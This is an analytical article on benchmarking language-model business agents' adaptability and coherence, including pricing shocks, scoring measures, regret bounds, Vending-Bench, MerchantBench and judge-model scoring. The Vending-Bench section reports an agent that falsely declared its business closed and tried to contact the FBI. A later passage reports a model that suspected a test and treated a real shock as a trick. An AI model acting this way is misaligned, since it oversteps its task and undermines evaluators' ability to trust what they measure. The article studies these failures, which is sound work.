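Agents need time to form a strategy before the shock if the test is to show whether they abandon it. Ahmed and colleagues left the market unchanged for 30 rounds because even the slowest models had stopped improving by about then. After the shock, each customer stayed for another 40 rounds, which gave the agents time to respond.

A short learning period also makes real shocks harder to distinguish from bad luck. Suppose monthly demand has a standard deviation of 10 units, and the agent estimates its normal level by averaging past months at the same price. The standard error of that average is 5 units after four months (10/√4) and 2 units after 25 months. If average demand then falls by 10 units, the agent with four months of history has good reason to wonder whether its estimate was too high. A slow response from that agent is weaker evidence of perseveration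 than the same response from one with 25 months of history.

### The competence check

Before testing whether an agent can find a new best price, a tester should check that it can find the best price in a stable market. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong without this check. In its October benchmark, the agent chooses among four actions in a series of cases, and a hidden rule determines which action is best. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. Random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100.

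Removing the rule change raised the eight models' scores by 6.2 points on average and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's by 14.7, but the weakest models gained less than 1 point. A tester who took a small gap between the two versions as a sign of adaptability would rate these weak models highly, even though they had learned so little that the change could hardly hurt them. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored only 8 with the change. GPT-6 Sol's score also barely moved, but it scored 62 with the change and was second-best at identifying what had changed. The gap should therefore be interpreted alongside the score in the unchanging version.

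The best-known pricing test for language models has a constantly changing market, so it can't serve as a ready-made competence check. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) has an agent set prices for 1, 4 or 10 products over 100 periods. The agent can look up its earlier prices, sales and profits, and keep notes. Customers' price sensitivity shifts from the first period onwards. In some markets, it rises or falls by a constant step, adding up to at most half its starting value over the run. In others, it moves in cycles, with swings of between a quarter and a half of the starting value. The score is the profit from the last 50 periods divided by the best possible profit.

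So there is no sudden shock, and the instructions don't mention that demand moves. They tell the agent to explore thoroughly because it would be costly to "lock in on a non-optimal price", which, if anything, suggests that the best price is fixed. A low score could mean that the agent can't find a good price or that it can't follow one that moves.

Fish and colleagues provide a proper competence check in a separate experiment adapted from a game between two firms. They removed the competitor, kept demand fixed and let each model set a price for 300 periods. A run succeeds if the agent settles on the best price, meaning that the 10th and 90th percentiles of its prices over the last 100 periods are both within 5% of that price. In the worked market, about four in five of those prices would have to be between 57 and 63. The competency score is the share of three runs that succeed.

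The reliability score comes from the two-firm game itself. Each run gets a number from 0 to 1 for how far prices rose from the competitive level towards the level that would maximise the firms' joint profit. Reliability is 1 minus the standard deviation of these numbers across runs, of which most models had 21. These are the results for the models that took both tests:

| Model | Moving market, 1 product | Moving market, 10 products | Competency | Reliability |
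| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 58.9% | 3 of 3 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 62.8% | 0 of 3 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.6% | 66.8% | 3 of 3 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3% | 58.7% | 3 of 3 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 46.7% | 3 of 3 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.8% | 39.1% | 2 of 3 | 0.61 |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the table is useful mainly for what it shows about the measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro never settled on the best price in the fixed market, yet it earned almost as much as GPT-5 in the moving one. This may be because profit changes little near its peak. In the worked market before any shock, a firm that charges 70 instead of 60 and makes 30 units still earns 1,500, or 94% of the best profit. An agent that kept trying prices 10 above and below the best one would earn high profits but fail the competency check every time.

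For the same reason, a high profit in the moving market doesn't prove that an agent followed the movement. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model in that test with 96.8%, followed the moving optimum closely with its prices in 10 of the 12 one-product markets, and it estimated drift rates and positions in a cycle in its notes. GPT-5 followed the optimum much less closely but still earned 88.6%.

Three runs are also very few, since an agent that settles on the best price only half the time would succeed in all three one time in eight. Reliability measures only consistency, so an agent could score a perfect 1 by making the same mistake in every run. A shock test still needs a similar measure, because if an agent's price varies by 15 between runs of an unchanging market, a move from 60 to 45 after a shock isn't good evidence of a response.

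The check should also cover the changed market, where demand is 70 minus the price. If a new agent with no history can't find the price of 45 and quantity of 25 units there, an experienced agent's failure to find them after a shock may have nothing to do with keeping its old strategy. If the new agent finds them within six months and the experienced one doesn't, the experienced agent's history is a much more likely cause.

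### Conditions for a valid test

An agent that adapts well must still be able to succeed after the shock. Suppose the firm in the worked example also pays 700 a month in rent. After demand falls, even the best decision loses 75 a month, so an agent that adapts perfectly still goes bankrupt eventually, and bankruptcy becomes a poor measure of adaptation. The old strategy must also do clearly worse than the new one, or the agent has no reason to change. Singh and colleagues enforce both conditions by keeping a changed task only if the old solution fails and an adapted one succeeds.

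The agent must be able to see evidence of the change. The demand rise in the four-case table may not meet this condition. At a price of 60, the number of willing customers grows from 40 to 60, but the firm has made only 40 units, so it still sells 40. If the harness reports only sales, that month's report is identical to the one before. The tester can add the number of customers turned away, or leave it out on purpose to see whether the agent ever makes extra units to check. If the number is left out, an agent that keeps its output at 40 has not ignored any evidence, so its behaviour isn't perseveration. Wang and colleagues deal with a similar problem by presenting their cases in small batches and reporting the payoffs after each batch. Even an agent that runs no trials of its own can then see its payoffs fall after the rule changes.

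Labels should not reveal the right response to the shock. If the product is sunscreen and the month is October, an agent may cut the price based on what it knows about sunscreen, without looking at the sales figures. Ahmed and colleagues name their product features A, B and C for this reason, and give customers and merchants equally neutral labels. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, since a human manager would be right to use such knowledge.

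Finally, every model should face the same shock schedule. If demand falls in month 31 for one perfect agent and in month 35 for another, the second earns 3,900 more because it had four more good months. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which simulates an hour of trading in a single asset, avoids this problem by running each setting with the same 50 seeds, which determine both the shock and the noise.

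### Matched shocks in a trade war

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) applies matched conditions to trade negotiations. Six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's markets over 20 quarters. Two types of agent run three countries each. The countries aren't equally strong, so the two types play each seed twice and swap countries the second time. The score combines growth, unemployment, inflation, the trade balance and whether countries meet their import and export targets.

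There are two shocks, each with a schedule fixed by the seed. "Technology controls" close one high-technology export route and impose a prohibitive tariff. The "energy crisis" halves the capacity of an energy exporter, along with its sales target, so the exporter isn't punished for missing a target it can no longer reach. Kong and colleagues compared three agents, all based on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model. PromptLLM sees only the current situation. MemoryLLM also remembers earlier negotiations in the same run. TACTIC, the researchers' own design, adds planning, profiles of its opponents and reflection on how past agreements turned out. Each agent played 12 episodes without a shock and 12 with each shock, 108 in all. The table gives the fall in the average score relative to the same agent's no-shock episodes:

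| Agent | Technology controls | Energy crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TACTIC | 16.7% | 25.3% |
| MemoryLLM | 29.6% | 38.1% |
| PromptLLM | 32.2% | 42.3% |

All three agents use the same model and face the same shocks, so TACTIC's smaller losses probably come from its harness rather than an easier schedule. But the test used only six seeds, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that designing the agent and the benchmark together may have favoured TACTIC. Without an oracle for comparison, we also can't tell how much of a 25% loss was avoidable.

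A bigger problem for testing adaptation is that both shocks begin in the first quarter and last until the end. The agents never get to know the market without the shock, and they carry over no memories from the no-shock episodes, so they have no earlier strategy to give up. In the worked market, this would be like starting the firm when demand is already 70 minus the price. The experiment compares how well the agents cope with harsher conditions, which is closer to a competence check in the changed market than to a test of whether they notice and respond to a change.

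## How is adaptability scored?

Kong and colleagues used the fall in score to judge how an agent copes with a shock, but other tests use other measures. The choice matters a great deal because, in the worked market, an agent that never reacts to anything can come first on one common measure and last on another.

### Four invented agents

Suppose the market in the worked example runs for 12 months, and at the start of month 7 demand falls without warning from 100 minus the price to 70 minus the price. The best decision then changes from 40 units at a price of 60 to 25 units at a price of 45.

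The adapter charges 60 and makes 40 units until the shock, loses 200 in month 7, and switches to charging 45 and making 25 units in month 8. The stayer charges 60 and makes 40 units all year. The trimmer starts at a price of 75, cuts it by 3 every month whatever happens, and always makes 40 units. The lucky agent charges 45 and makes 25 units all year, which is a poor choice before the shock but happens to be the best one after it.

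| Agent | Average profit, months 4–6 | Profit in month 7 | Average profit, months 10–12 | Total for the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter | 1,600 | −200 | 625 | 12,525 |
| Stayer | 1,600 | −200 | −200 | 8,400 |
| Trimmer | 1,525 | −59 | 319 | 9,336 |
| Lucky agent | 625 | 625 | 625 | 7,500 |

Only the adapter would have acted differently without the shock. A good measure of adaptability should therefore rank it first and give the other three no credit.

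### Measures based on profit

Profit retention is the average profit after the shock divided by the average profit before it. Using months 4–6 as the period before the shock and months 10–12 as the period after, the adapter retains 625/1,600, or 39%, and the lucky agent retains 100%. An agent scores higher on this measure if it did badly before the shock. Dividing by the 39% that an oracle would retain doesn't fix this, because the adapter then scores 100% and the lucky agent 256%.

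A related measure subtracts the agent's best pre-shock result from its late post-shock result. Ahmed and colleagues do this with the share of customers won, comparing the last ten rounds with the earlier peak. This is more reasonable in their market than in the worked one because their agent can supply all product features at the same cost, so a fully adapted agent could win about as often after the preference swap as before. In the worked market, the adapter scores 625 − 1,600 = −975 and the lucky agent scores 0.

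Using the peak also exaggerates the loss. If results vary randomly around a constant average, the best of 30 periods will typically be about two standard deviations above it, so the agent seems to have lost something even though nothing changed. Comparing two averages avoids this.

Recovery time depends on what counts as recovery. If the firm must regain 90% of its old profit, even the adapter never recovers. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of how models adapt using the history in their input, instead count the steps until an agent comes close to the oracle. If the threshold is 562.5, which is 90% of the new best profit, the adapter recovers after one bad month, the lucky agent recovers immediately, and the other two never recover.

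Runs in which the agent never recovers need to stay in the results. If an agent recovers after one month in two runs and never in the other eight, averaging only the two recovered runs would give a recovery time of one month, which makes a mostly unresponsive agent look fast.

Regret, the agent's shortfall from the oracle, can be added up over the six months after the shock:

(625 − profit in month 7) + … + (625 − profit in month 12).

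The adapter's regret is 825, all of it from month 7, when it could not yet have known about the shock. The trimmer's is 2,619, the stayer's is 4,950 and the lucky agent's is 0. To find out how much regret comes from relying on outdated evidence, Run and Ding suggest also testing the agent with its history from before the change removed at exactly the right moment. If the agent then does much better, the old history was hurting its performance.

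Including the months before the shock puts the adapter first, with a regret of 825, ahead of the trimmer with 4,014, the stayer with 4,950 and the lucky agent with 5,850. But regret over the whole year reflects general competence as well as adaptation. An agent that earned only 900 a month before the shock and then adapted exactly as the adapter did would have a regret of 5,025, slightly worse than the stayer's. Run and Ding criticize average results for the same reason, since one agent can do well before a change and fail afterwards, while another recovers but earns less in calm periods.

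When an agent has competitors, the oracle's profit depends on the agent too. In the market of Ahmed and colleagues, a strong agent forces its rivals to lower their margins, which reduces what an oracle could have earned against them. The researchers therefore calculate the oracle's profit a second time, using the median strength of the rivals' offers across all the models tested, so that every agent is compared with the same benchmark.

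### Measures based on decisions

The response ratio is the actual change in a decision divided by the optimal change. For price, comparing month 6 with the average of months 10–12, it is

(late price − price in month 6) / (45 − 60).

The adapter scores (45 − 60)/(−15) = 1 and the stayer scores 0. But the trimmer also scores 1, because it charged 60 in month 6 and its prices in the last three months were 48, 45 and 42.

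The tester solves this problem by subtracting the agent's price in the same months of the no-shock control, instead of its price in month 6. The trimmer's average price in months 10–12 is 45 with or without the shock, so its response is 0, while the adapter still scores 1. The same formula for output gives the adapter (25 − 40)/(25 − 40) = 1 and every other agent 0.

A response ratio measures movement, so a perfect score doesn't mean the agent reached the right price. An agent that would have charged 80 without the shock and charges 65 after it also scores 1, though it is still 20 above the best price. The price and quantity ratios also have to be read together. A firm that can't reduce its output from 40 units does best at a price of 35, which gives a price response of 1.67 that would look excessive without the quantity ratio.

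A tester can also count perseverative errors, as in card-sorting tests. Prices need a margin of tolerance, so suppose an error is any month from month 8 on in which the price is within 5 of the old best price of 60. The stayer then makes five errors and the other three agents make none. If the tester counts errors by output instead, with the same margin, the stayer and the trimmer each make five, because both keep making 40 units.

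When shocks are smaller and sales are noisy, the count has to start later. In the earlier example, where average demand fell from 40 to 30, it has to start after seven months.

Overshoot is how far a decision goes past its new best value, as a share of the optimal change. The trimmer's price falls to 42, which is 3 too low, so its overshoot is 3/15, or 20%. The stayer's overshoot is zero because it never changes its price. A brief overshoot can be a useful experiment, so it is better to record both its size and how long it lasts.

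Card-sorting researchers also measure the opposite of perseveration. Li and colleagues use "failure to maintain set" for abandoning a sorting rule after at least five correct answers in a row, without any negative feedback. The market equivalent is abandoning a good price and quantity when nothing has changed. One way to score this is to take the profit the agent would have earned in the no-shock control by keeping its month 6 decisions, and subtract the profit it actually earned. The trimmer loses an average of 420 a month by continuing to cut its price in a calm market, while the other three lose nothing.

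Here are all the measures together:

| Measure | Adapter | Stayer | Trimmer | Lucky agent | Adapter alone in first place? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit retention | 39% | −13% | 21% | 100% | No |
| Late profit minus earlier peak | −975 | −1,800 | −1,281 | 0 | No |
| Months until recovery | 1 | Never | Never | 0 | No |
| Regret after the shock | 825 | 4,950 | 2,619 | 0 | No |
| Regret over the whole year | 825 | 4,950 | 4,014 | 5,850 | Yes |
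| Price response, before and after | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Tied |
| Price response, against control | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Quantity response, against control | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Perseverative errors in price | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Tied |
| Perseverative errors in quantity | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Tied |
| Price overshoot | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | Tied |
| Monthly loss in a calm market | 0 | 0 | 420 | 0 | Tied |

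Only the two response scores measured against the control rank the adapter first and give the others zero. Regret over the whole year also ranks the adapter first, but it ranks the others by how much they earned, even though none of them adapted.

### Why the comparison has to change with the market

The oracle in these calculations switches from 60 and 40 to 45 and 25 when the shock arrives. Regret against such a moving comparison is called dynamic regret:

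dynamic regret = sum over all months of (best possible profit that month − agent's profit that month).

Many studies of repeated decisions instead compare an agent with the best fixed strategy, the single decision that would have earned the most over the whole run. In the worked market, no fixed decision in whole numbers beats a price of 52 with 48 units. It earns 1,536 a month before the shock and loses 24 a month after it, for a total of 9,072. The stayer earns only 672 (7%) less than that, and the trimmer earns more. But the stayer falls 37% short of an oracle that can switch, which earns 13,350.

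The fixed strategy is a bad standard because it doesn't adapt either. The two standards differ by 4,278 over the year, and would differ by ten times as much in a run ten times as long with the shock still halfway through. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) make the general point in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* that the gap can grow in proportion to time, so low regret against a fixed strategy does not guarantee low dynamic regret.

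### How low can regret be?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses among several slot machines, or "arms", whose average payouts are unknown. On every turn, the gambler plays one machine and learns only what that machine paid. A firm faces a similar problem if we treat each combination of price and quantity as a machine, since it sees the profit only from the combination it chose. In a non-stationary bandit, the average payouts change over time.

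Mathematicians have worked out how slowly regret can grow with the number of turns, T, for an algorithm that has to cope with any market of a given kind. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the main results are:

| Market | Growth of regret | Effect of a longer run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never changes, and one option is clearly best | log T | Average regret per turn soon becomes tiny |
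| A fixed number of sudden changes | √T | Average regret halves when the run is 4 times as long |
| Gradual or sudden change, with a fixed total amount | T^(2/3) | Average regret halves when the run is 8 times as long |
| Keeps changing at the same pace | T | Average regret does not fall |

Garivier and Moulines (2008) proved in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that no algorithm can guarantee dynamic regret that grows more slowly than √T when payouts change suddenly. Besbes and colleagues proved the T^(2/3) result. Regret also grows with the square root of the number of sudden changes, so quadrupling that number at least doubles the unavoidable regret.

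Garivier and Moulines also found that an algorithm with very low regret in a calm market must have high regret in some changing market. Suppose a bad option becomes the best one for a while and nothing else changes. An algorithm that hardly ever tries that option will probably miss the change. They showed that the product of the regrets in the two markets must be at least proportional to T, the number of turns. Ignoring constants, an algorithm whose regret is only 9 over 10,000 calm turns must have a regret of about 1,100 in some changing market, while one whose regret is 100 in the calm market might also keep its regret to 100 in the changing one.

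The hidden rise in demand in the previous section is similar, because the firm can discover it only by occasionally making more than it expects to sell. So an agent that never experiments may score perfectly in a no-shock control but miss this kind of shock.

These results concern worst cases and long runs, so they don't set a pass mark for a firm that operates for 12 months. But they show that even the best possible agent's average regret need not approach zero in a market that keeps changing.

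### Algorithms to compare with

Simple algorithms make useful baselines, because a language model that can't beat them adds little. But an algorithm made for a stable market is too easy to beat after a shock. A well-known example is UCB (upper confidence bound), which scores each option by its past average, adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried, and chooses the option with the highest total. Garivier and Moulines tested it on three machines over 10,000 turns. The first two paid out 50% and 30% of the time. The third normally paid out 40% of the time, but 90% between turns 3,000 and 5,000.

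UCB found the improved third machine quickly because it had rarely tried that machine, which made the machine's bonus large. When the machine got worse again, UCB was very slow to leave it. If UCB had played the machine on all 2,000 good turns, the machine's average would need another 8,000 turns to fall from 90% to 50%, and only 5,000 were left. The bonus for the other machines makes UCB switch somewhat sooner. The ordering rule in Baek and colleagues' inventory test had the same weakness.

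There are three standard ways to let an algorithm forget:

- A sliding window uses only the most recent observations. With a window of four months, the old market has no influence from the fifth month after the shock.
- Discounting reduces the weight of older observations gradually. If each month counts for 80% as much as the next, an observation still has 41% of its original weight four months later.
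- Change detection tests whether recent results differ too much from earlier ones, and makes the algorithm start learning again if they do.

The best window or discount depends on how changeable the market is, as with the forecasting weights discussed earlier. Garivier and Moulines set theirs using the true length of the test and number of changes, which an agent in a silent shock test doesn't know. With these settings, discounting did almost as well as the sliding window. In *An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms*, Chen (2025) found a much larger difference in simulations built from film ratings and other data. A well-configured window adapted to change, while the regret of discounted UCB grew in proportion to time. The same language model could therefore look good or bad depending on which baseline it is compared with.

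Change-detection methods can work without being told how often the market changes. However, in *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) found an error in the proof behind MASTER, the best-known method of this kind, and they believe the error can't be repaired. They also calculated that, even in their simplest experiments, MASTER's detector could not have raised an alarm within 10 billion billion episodes.

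*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a more practical method. It runs an ordinary bandit algorithm, tries a few chosen options at regular intervals whether or not they look good, and restarts the algorithm when the average result of one of them shifts. In simulations of nine kinds of bandit problem, with 50,000 turns and 15 runs each, the method had lower regret than its competitors. In a separate test with continuous random drift, it stopped outperforming its competitor in two of three settings once the drift became large, though that competitor was given the true amount of change.

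Bandit algorithms also need adjusting to suit a firm. The worked market has 143 combinations of 13 prices and 11 quantities, and an algorithm that treats them as unrelated couldn't try each one once in ten years of monthly decisions. Algorithms made for pricing learn faster because they assume that demand changes smoothly with price. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Dynamic Pricing under Non-Stationarity*, explain that simpler pricing algorithms detect changes by comparing average demand at two or three fixed prices. In the worked market, demand would fall from 40 units to 10 at a price of 60, and from 55 to 25 at a price of 45. The drop of 30 at both prices reveals the new demand curve. Zhao and colleagues' own algorithm, for markets with many customer and product characteristics, experiments more often after it detects a change. They also cite work by Keskin and others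 on choosing prices and orders together when demand may change, which is closer to the worked market's problem.

A fair baseline should have the same information as the language model and some way to forget old results. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (September 2026) compares language-model bidders in local electricity markets with an algorithm that mostly repeats its best bid so far and occasionally tries a random one. They did about equally well until the market changed. Afterwards, the algorithm did much worse, while the language models were hardly affected. But the language models could read the updated market conditions, while the algorithm had to rediscover good bids by trial and error, so the result doesn't show that language models would beat an algorithm built for change. Ahmed and colleagues' baselines, two bandit algorithms called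 Thompson sampling and EXP4, also had less information than the language models. They learned only from wins and losses, while the language models also saw the winning product and its price.

*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Ito and Imaizumi, 2025) gives a proof that the kind of neural network behind language models can, in principle, be trained to reach nearly the best possible dynamic regret. The proof builds on MASTER's argument, so the error there may affect it too. It also concerns networks trained specifically on decision problems rather than general-purpose chat models.

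### A minimum set of measures

A test in the worked market should report at least four measures. Dynamic regret is the best measure of the outcome, and the tester should report it separately for the months before and after the shock, so that the lucky agent's zero after the shock appears next to its 5,850 before it. To measure behaviour, the tester should report the price response and the quantity response, both relative to the no-shock control. To measure false reactions, the tester can use the average monthly loss in calm runs, provided that those runs include ordinary bad months. The crude rule from earlier, which switches to a price of 55 and a quantity of 35 units after any month with demand of 30 or less, would lose about 60 a month in such runs.

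Averaging the measures into one adaptability score would hide mistakes that cancel out. An agent that cuts its price from 60 to 30 after the shock but keeps making 40 units has a price response of 2 and a quantity response of 0. These average to a perfect 1, but the firm earns 400 a month instead of 625.

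## How is coherence scored, and can it reward a failing strategy?

Some of the best-known tests of business agents score coherence rather than adaptation. Coherence is consistency over time between an agent's goal, its stated reasons and its actions. Any good manager is coherent, but so is the stayer from the previous section, which charges 60 and makes 40 units whatever happens.

### Three things called coherence

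Researchers use "coherence" in at least three senses. It can mean that an agent keeps reading reports and placing orders until the end of the run, that its actions agree with the reasons it gives, or that its decisions keep serving the same goal.

Suppose the stayer writes every month that the firm sells a premium product, so it will hold the price and keep enough stock for all its regular customers. When demand falls in month 7, the stayer starts losing 200 a month, or 1,200 by the end of the year, while the adapter earns 2,925 over the same six months.

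The stayer submits a valid decision in all 12 months, so it gets full marks for continued operation. Its price and quantity also follow from its stated reason every time, so the adapter can't beat it on either measure. The adapter would even score lower than the stayer if a tester compared each month's reasons with those of the month before, because it has to drop its old explanation in month 8.

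Only the third sense of coherence distinguishes the two agents. If the goal is profit, making 40 units at a price of 60 no longer serves it once the agent has seen that only 10 people bought. This sense is also the hardest to score, because an agent can lose money without making a mistake. In month 7 both agents lose 200, though neither made a mistake given what it knew.

### Vending-Bench and its successor

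In February 2025, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested long-term coherence by giving agents a simulated vending machine to run, $500 and a daily fee of $2. The test followed up a suggestion by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that models lacked the coherence to work on long tasks. Each job in the simulation is easy, but a run can last 2,000 messages. Backlund and Petersson recorded each agent's final net worth and how long it kept selling.

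Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the models tested, all of which are now obsolete. It averaged $2,218 over five runs and kept selling for 82% of a run on average. One person, who played for five hours, reached $844 and never stopped selling. In Sonnet's shortest run, it tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived, concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed. When its account was still charged the daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI. The agent had stopped operating, but its actions were still consistent with its reasons, since someone who really had closed a business would object to the fee.

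Backlund and Petersson praised Sonnet for finding the winning strategy and being able to "stick to it for the entire run". In their market, a strategy that works early on will mostly keep working, because the simulator fixes each product's usual price, basic sales and price sensitivity once, and then adjusts sales only for things like the weather and the day of the week. The test therefore can't distinguish an agent that keeps a good strategy because the evidence supports it from one that would keep any strategy. The stayer would also get a perfect score for how long sales continue, because it still sells 10 units a month while it loses money.

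Andon Labs' successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, adds some shocks: deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. Each run lasts a simulated year and is scored only on the final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages over six runs of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which earned less than its predecessor, Opus 5. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, a description of the test by the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, far more than any of these averages.

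A bank balance doesn't show why Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending simulation, makes the general point that final outcomes reveal little about the causes of success or failure. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, came only 12th in November. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the model knew the benchmark's paper and suspected a test throughout. It assumed a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up, bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. An agent that treats a supply shock as a trick may fail to adapt even though it has noticed the shock.

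### A year in an online shop

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate the senses of coherence. Its agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days and can act every 12 hours. The shop holds no stock and can list up to 50 of 98,843 products, whose daily demand comes from a real Chinese wholesale marketplace. When a customer orders, the shop pays the supplier at once but is paid only after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews also come late, so the agent has to connect them with decisions it made days earlier.

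Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two harnesses, with three runs of each pairing, for 48 runs in all. The ReAct harness offers little more than the shop's 26 tools, while Hermes adds code execution, planning, lasting memory and procedures the agent can write for itself. For comparison, three people with no e-commerce experience each ran the shop for a simulated year. The researchers also ran it for a simulated year using a simple rule that drops products each day if they have not sold for a week or have supplier problems, and picks new ones from a market report.

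The best pairing, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, ended with 59,460 yuan, or 27.3% of the human average of 217,610. Six of the 16 pairings earned less than the simple rule. Several of the models now have stronger successors, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

The researchers distinguish operational from strategic coherence. Operational coherence means that the agent keeps running the shop and follows up on its earlier decisions. They measure activity over the agent's least active 30 days, as the share of decision windows in which it used at least one of the shop's tools.

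| Operator | Harness | Final assets (yuan) | Active windows in the least active 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | – | 217,610 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Hermes | 59,460 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hermes | 52,930 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ReAct | 40,890 | 99% |
| Simple rule | – | 24,480 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | ReAct | 20,660 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ReAct | 6,560 | 31% |

The simple rule scores 100% for activity but earns less than half as much as Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, which in one month used barely a fifth of its windows. Across all 16 pairings, the correlation between activity and final assets is about 0.3, which is weak enough that it could be due to chance. The measure is also easy to satisfy, since an agent that checked its bank balance twice a day and changed nothing would score 100%.

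Strategic coherence has two parts. Goal consistency means that decisions keep serving the long-term objective, here the shop's final assets. "Evidence-calibrated adaptation" concerns how an agent keeps or revises its policy as evidence builds up. The second part improves on rewarding an agent for sticking to its strategy, because a justified change counts as coherent.

Shi and colleagues assess strategic coherence by looking for failures in the agents' records, and don't give it a single score. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover, although useful actions were still available. It then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision windows. In another, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly recalled on day 282 that the test would end on day 285. With 83 days left, it stopped filling empty places on its shelf, and it noticed the mistake only after day 285 had passed.

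A run by Claude Opus 4.8 most closely resembles the stayer. The agent wrongly inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, when each product had its own demand. Acting on this belief, it cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322, although its instructions warned that empty places reduce exposure. Checking only whether its actions matched its reasons would not have revealed the mistake during those nine months.

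### Did the shop follow the market?

To see whether agents kept up with changing demand, the researchers rank every product in the catalogue by its demand each month. A shop's alignment is the average rank of the products it has on sale, from 0 to 100. The human participants' alignment rose from 56.1 in June to above 80 in December and January. The simple rule's alignment stayed close to 50, and the models improved less than the human participants or less consistently.

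Alignment can rise by luck, when products the shop already sells come into season. Shi and colleagues therefore also compare each month with a version of the same shop that spreads its yearly mix of products evenly over all months. Suppose fans rank at 90 in the summer half of the year and 20 in the winter half, and heaters do the reverse. A shop that switches between them has an alignment of 90, while its evenly spread version has 55, so it gains 35. A shop that sells both equally all year gains nothing. The comparison works much like a no-shock control, since it removes the alignment the agent would have had without changing anything. Larger gains were associated with higher final assets across the 48 runs.

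High alignment is still only partial evidence of adaptation to shocks. It is common knowledge that heaters sell in winter, so an agent can follow the seasons without learning from its own sales. The supplier shocks are sudden, but each ends within one to four weeks, and agents are told in their instructions that such problems usually pass, so waiting is often the right response. High alignment doesn't guarantee profit either. Opus 4.8's alignment improved late in the year while its average shelf shrank from 37 products to 12, but its profit did not improve.

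Final assets also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3% of the average for GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct and 55.1% for Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes. With only three runs, Qwen's average is uncertain by about 19,000 yuan, so its lead of 6,500 yuan over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be luck. Like the reliability score in the pricing test by Fish and colleagues, the standard deviation measures only consistency, so a low value isn't a sign of good strategy.

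### Scoring reasons with a judge model

Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, turn the agreement between reasons and actions into a number. Their agents manage portfolios of shares. In each round, the agent writes an analysis and proposes trades, and the harness then adjusts the proposal to fit its limits. Five older models traded through a year of past prices in 26 rounds. Six newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, traded with simulated money on 18 days in June and July 2026. The score is

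coherence = ½ × agreement + ½ × judge's rating.

Agreement is the fraction of proposed trades that go in the same direction as a signal. Qu and Chen calculate the signal from a stock's past price rise, its earnings surprise and the news about it. For the rating, a second language model, called the judge model, reads the analysis, the signals and the final portfolio, and scores from 1 to 5 how well the portfolio follows from the analysis. The judge is instructed to ignore profit.

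Agreement averaged 0.58 over the year and 0.63 in the live test, where chance is 0.5. The judges' ratings, rescaled to 0–1, averaged only 0.28 and 0.40 respectively. One agent recommended holding less Tesla but bought more. Others ranked their shares carefully and then held nearly equal amounts of each, or argued for companies they didn't buy. Some of this mismatch came from the harness, which can flatten or clip what an agent proposes before the result is judged.

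The agreement half handles sudden change poorly because its price signal runs from twelve months ago to one month ago, leaving out the latest month. After a crash, the signal can still point to buying, so an agent that sold promptly could lose marks. In the worked market, a comparable signal might be that the price should fall whenever profit falls. The price-cutter from the section on shock design would match that signal every time, even after a rise in costs, when it should raise its price. The size of a change also doesn't affect agreement, so cutting the price from 60 to 59 counts as much as cutting it to 45.

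The judge has a different weakness, which is that it can reward a failing strategy if the agent explains it well. Suppose the stayer argues in month 10 that the fall in sales is temporary, that a price of 60 protects a margin of 40 a unit, and that full stock will let the firm profit from the rebound. Its decision follows from this analysis, so the judge would probably rate it highly. An adapter that writes "sold 10 at 60, try 45 and make 25" gives the judge much less reasoning to rate. Telling the judge to ignore profit makes sense, since profit can be luck, but it also removes the most obvious sign that the stayer's reasons are wrong.

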